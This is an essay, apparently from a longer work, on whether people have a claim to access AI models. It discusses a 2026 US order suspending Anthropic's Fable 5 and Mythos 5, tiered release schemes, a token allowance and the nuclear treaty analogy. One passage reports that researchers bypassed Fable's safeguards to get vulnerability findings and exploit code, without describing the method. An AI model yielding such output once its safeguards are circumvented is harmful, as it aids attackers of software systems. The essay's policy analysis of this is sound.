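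People who would never exist probably have no right to be born, because if humanity died out, there would be nobody whose claim to exist had gone unmet. A contractualist who compares only individuals' objections therefore can't explain why extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive today. Many people believe it would be much worse, and they can say so without attributing rights to possible people. The loss of humanity's future can be a weighty reason against releasing a model even if it wrongs no one in particular.

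Appealing to the distant future also creates difficulties for those who think harming people is worse than failing to help them. MacAskill and Mogensen argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that everyday actions have enormous long-term effects that nobody can foresee. Driving to a shop slightly changes when other people get home, which eventually changes which children are born and what they do, leading to many harms and many benefits. If harms count for more than benefits of the same size, you should do as little as possible. In the working paper version, they prefer to respond by accepting a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long term. An opponent of open weights who accepted this duty would have to give the long-term benefits of a release, such as faster medical research, as much attention as the dangers.

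Some future people do have straightforward claims. If someone misused a model to release a disease that kept returning for fifty years, it would kill children born decades later. Once those children exist, they have the same right to life as anyone else, and it would be strange to ignore them because the developer acted before they were born. Counting them raises the expected number of deaths, perhaps several times over, which strengthens the expected-value case against releasing the model. But it doesn't raise the risk that any one person faces, so it may not change the verdict of ex ante contractualism.

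## What the access claim can still require when release is restricted

When a government rightly restricts a model, some people give up something useful to make others safer. If they had a right to the model, the government has infringed it and, like Thomson's starving man, may still owe them something. If danger prevented such a right from existing, as Tasioulas's account implies, they may still have a right to a safer form of access. It would also be unfair to leave the whole cost of a precaution with the people it happens to exclude. These considerations support five duties:

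- The government should publish its reasons. People who don't know what danger a restriction addresses can't judge whether it passes a proportionality test.
- It should allow the least restrictive form of access that is safe enough, because any further loss protects nobody.
- It should set a date to review the restriction, since a model that is unusually dangerous in June may be ordinary by December.
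- It should not exclude people arbitrarily because of their nationality or wealth. If danger is the reason for a restriction, only a difference in danger can justify admitting one person and refusing another.
- It should help to replace what people lose, for example with free hosted access, public computing or gated access for researchers.

A company that withholds its own model may have similar duties, but usually weaker ones.

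### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, it received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

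Americans lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users and switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, who could still use its other models. The order also stopped Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its cyberdefence programme. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme.

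Access returned in stages. On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The public still couldn't use Fable, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government did not publish the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis. The most likely basis is a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power over chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

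Most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from Anthropic. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If so, switching Fable off did almost nothing to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government published no evidence that outsiders could use to check it.

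### Which duties the government met

The government didn't meet the duty to give public reasons. Just Security asked only for the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. Officials could reply that describing a flaw in a model's safeguards teaches people to exploit it, but they could have explained all of this without publishing the prompts. The closest they came to giving a public reason was when the controls ended and Lutnick, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks," the usual term in export control for goods reaching the wrong people.

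The restriction was probably broader than necessary, at least after the first few days. Fable already passed requests on some risky topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. During its investigation, the government could have asked Anthropic to do the same with all software security work, leaving Fable available to translators and teachers. Anthropic eventually adopted a similar but narrower remedy, training a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which CyberScoop expected to make Fable harder to use for cyberdefence.

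The government's best defence is that on June 12 it may not have known how much the technique could unlock. When officials suspect a serious flaw in a hosted model, they can reasonably have it switched off before looking for a narrower measure, because the company can easily switch it back on. That justifies acting quickly, but not withholding the reasons for more than two weeks.

The controls lasted only 18 days, but the government announced no review date, so a hospital that relied on Fable couldn't tell whether to wait or change supplier. Some uncertainty remained after the controls ended. DW reports that Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on its future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

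The order's use of nationality is especially hard to defend. A government might treat users abroad differently because its police can't arrest them, but the order went by citizenship rather than location. It covered a German engineer living in California but not an American criminal living in Berlin. Fear of espionage could justify excluding people who work for hostile governments, but not excluding all citizens of allied countries. When the controls ended, some American organisations already had Mythos 5 back, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

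The order didn't exclude anyone for being poor, but gated access can effectively exclude those with less money. Large companies have staff to apply for it and existing relationships with the developer, which small organisations often lack.

People had substitutes, though the government didn't provide them. Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models were good enough for most of what Fable's users needed. They fell further short for security teams that needed Mythos 5.

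Anthropic complained that the order didn't come from a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It didn't object to the government having power over releases. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should block or reverse the release of top-tier models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

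The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the administration's action may have been legitimate. It suggests that Congress give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. This would suit an emergency, because the government could act at once but would soon have to defend its decision.

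### Unpublished rules for later releases

Reasons for a single decision aren't enough if officials make later decisions under secret rules. In late June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, at the administration's request. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House didn't plan to publish it, and that it explicitly doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them. It was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

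People who can't see the criteria for access can't show that officials excluded them arbitrarily. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that grants the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. A White House official, however, told CNBC that the government doesn't approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how decisions about access are moving out of open politics more broadly.

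Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them. The government could still publish which dangers it tests for, who decides and how to appeal. Tech Policy Press recommends that any threshold, public or classified, should only trigger a fuller assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities and of any plan to publish its weights. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. Under American law, these would probably include clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court.

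### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November Anthropic chose to pause the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the pause would last until the company's filters against misuse improved.

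In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this delay doesn't affect the company's current models. The release pause doesn't take existing models away from anyone either, so it needs less justification than the June order.

Anthropic published its reasons at once, in more than 4,000 words. It also set January as the date for reconsidering the training delay, which Amodei said he could extend if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The release pause has a condition for ending but no fixed date, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition. Users would have more reason to trust that decision if outsiders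 tested the filters and published the results.

Amodei wants the law to require checks of this kind. His proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

If the company's staff and chosen customers keep using a new model during a long pause, outsiders could fairly ask for gated access on published terms.

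### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose making these decisions by rule instead of case by case. Their scheme, dated July 2025 and reissued in February 2026, works roughly like this:

1. Government AI safety institutes work with biologists, chemists and other specialists to identify specific threats, such as the creation of a new pathogen or an automated cyberattack. They set a risk threshold and a method of testing for each threat. Security agencies can contribute classified knowledge.
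2. Before releasing a model, the developer assesses it against these standards. It could present the results as a safety case, which sets out precise claims about the model's safety and the evidence for them.
3. If the model is below the thresholds, the developer can publish its weights. Özcan and colleagues expect this to remain appropriate for most systems.
4. If the model is above a threshold but has clear scientific benefits, credentialed researchers can download it under security rules. Others can use a "sandbox," a controlled environment in which they can experiment with the model without getting the weights.
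5. If no tier is safe enough, the developer does not release the model.
6. The tiers can change as safeguards improve. For example, better ways of tracing copies might make it safe to share more capable models.

Özcan and colleagues don't give numerical thresholds. They acknowledge that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

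An access claim could justify a looser threshold for less serious harms, but not for helping people cause mass death, because the potential victims' claims are too strong. Suppose a downloadable model helps fraudsters write slightly more convincing emails but also gives people without reliable internet their first good medical adviser. A regulator that considered only harm might restrict the download, but one that also recognised a right to basic AI should probably allow it and deal with the fraud in other ways.

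The access claim would also change who qualifies for gated downloads. A requirement of "clear scientific benefit" excludes a health ministry that needs the model to run clinics in a country where no hosted service is available, so serious unmet need should also qualify. If "credentialed" means employed by a famous university, the requirement excludes capable researchers in poor countries. The developer should publish its criteria and allow appeals, and governments could pay for the secure computers that poorer laboratories would need.

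The scheme would also need a deadline for repeating inconclusive tests. Otherwise, a developer that would rather sell hosted access could keep its weights private by never finishing the tests.

For a model above every threshold, the developer should explain its decision, offer a hosted version if that is safe enough, and test again when a comparable model becomes available for download.

### Frazier's guaranteed minimum

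Permission to use a model does little for someone who can't afford it. Frazier wants Congress to create a "Token Floor," a guaranteed monthly allowance of AI use for every American. Companies measure and price the use of language models in tokens, which are fragments of text. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk through a new AI Access Fund, and people could spend them on any certified provider's models. The money would come from a charge on large AI developers' revenue, or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises internet connections.

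Frazier imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice, and her insurer used AI to reject her claim. But her own free chatbot stops after five exchanges. With the allowance, she could get legal help from one model and business advice from another.

Letting people choose their provider would make restrictions on any one model less harmful. If Maria had relied on Fable in June, she could have used her tokens on another company's model the same evening. A charge on frontier developers would also be fair if the government restricted open weights, since those developers would face less competition from models that people can download for free.

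Frazier doesn't say how large the allowance should be. An allowance of $5 a month for each of about 340 million people would cost roughly $20 billion a year, more than twice what the Universal Service Fund spends. Diverting that fund's money would also leave less for the internet connections people need to use AI.

Tokens replace only some of what people lose when they can't download a model. They give Maria more use of hosted models, but they don't help someone who can't trust any host or a researcher who needs to examine the weights. The proposal also covers only Americans, so it does nothing for most of the foreigners whom the June order targeted. A human right would require some arrangement between countries.

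### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to combine a right to a technology with limits on its most dangerous use. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as it keeps its non-proliferation promises. Members also agreed to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible, while considering developing countries' needs. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

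A treaty on AI could offer a similar bargain. Countries that agreed not to publish or acquire the weights of models above a certain danger level would get help with AI for health, education and research.

Many developing countries complain that they never received the full benefits of the nuclear treaty. Supplier countries restrict exports of sensitive technology, especially for enriching uranium. In 2008 they exempted India from some of these restrictions, although it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Countries that had kept their promises could reasonably ask what they had gained by joining. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers also still have their weapons. Suppliers reply that Article IV doesn't promise anyone a particular technology, and that a plant enriching uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs.

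Model weights are a little like uranium enrichment technology, and hosted access is like imported reactor fuel. A country can run power stations on imported fuel, but it then depends on its suppliers. To reduce that dependence, the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails. An AI equivalent might be a capable model run on computers that several countries control jointly, so that no single government could switch it off. The treaty creating it should specify how much computing power each member would get, because a vague promise to share as fully as possible would invite complaints.

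The comparison with nuclear technology fails once a model's weights are public. Inspectors can measure a country's uranium to see if any is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppliers can stop sending fuel to a country that breaks the rules, but a developer can't cut off a downloaded model. Sharing the technology and then checking how people use it could therefore work for hosted models, and perhaps for gated copies in inspected data centres, but not for downloaded models.

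Article IV also gives the right to states rather than individuals, so a government could receive everything it is owed under the treaty and still deny its critics access to AI.

### Whether these duties need a right

A sceptic could accept all five duties without believing in any right to AI. A sensible government would want to publish its reasons and keep restrictions narrow anyway, because published reasons help people find mistakes and narrower restrictions preserve more benefits. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order arbitrary because it didn't follow from formal tests or agreed thresholds, and that criticism is convincing without any mention of human rights.

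A right gives excluded people standing to complain. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a place called Nowheresville, where people may be kind to one another but nobody has rights. If officials there treat you badly, you can regret it or ask them to be kinder, but you can't claim that they owed you better.

Suppose a doctor in Nairobi lost access to Fable in June. If the five duties are only good policy, the US government made a mistake that American voters can punish, but the doctor can't vote in American elections. If she has a right, the government owed her its reasons too, and it can't excuse its silence by saying that most people were unaffected.

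Standing can also change what a government should do. Suppose that fairly assessing applications from poor countries would cost $2 million and admit 40 researchers whose work would be worth $1 million in total. A government that cared only about total benefits would not assess them. If the applicants have a right to fair consideration, the government can't refuse just because the cost exceeds the benefit, although a high enough cost could still justify refusing.

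A moral right doesn't by itself let the doctor challenge a restriction in court, and a legislature could grant legal standing without recognising a human right to AI. Lawsuits could also delay an urgent restriction, as they might under Montana's right-to-compute law. To prevent this, courts could keep a dangerous model's weights private until they had decided the case. They could restore access to a hosted model sooner, with tighter filters.

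Much of the doctor's complaint would stand without a right to AI. An order that excludes people merely because of their citizenship may be unfair discrimination, whatever it excludes them from. But a government could end the discrimination by denying the model to everyone. The access claim adds that people who need AI should still have some adequate way to use it.
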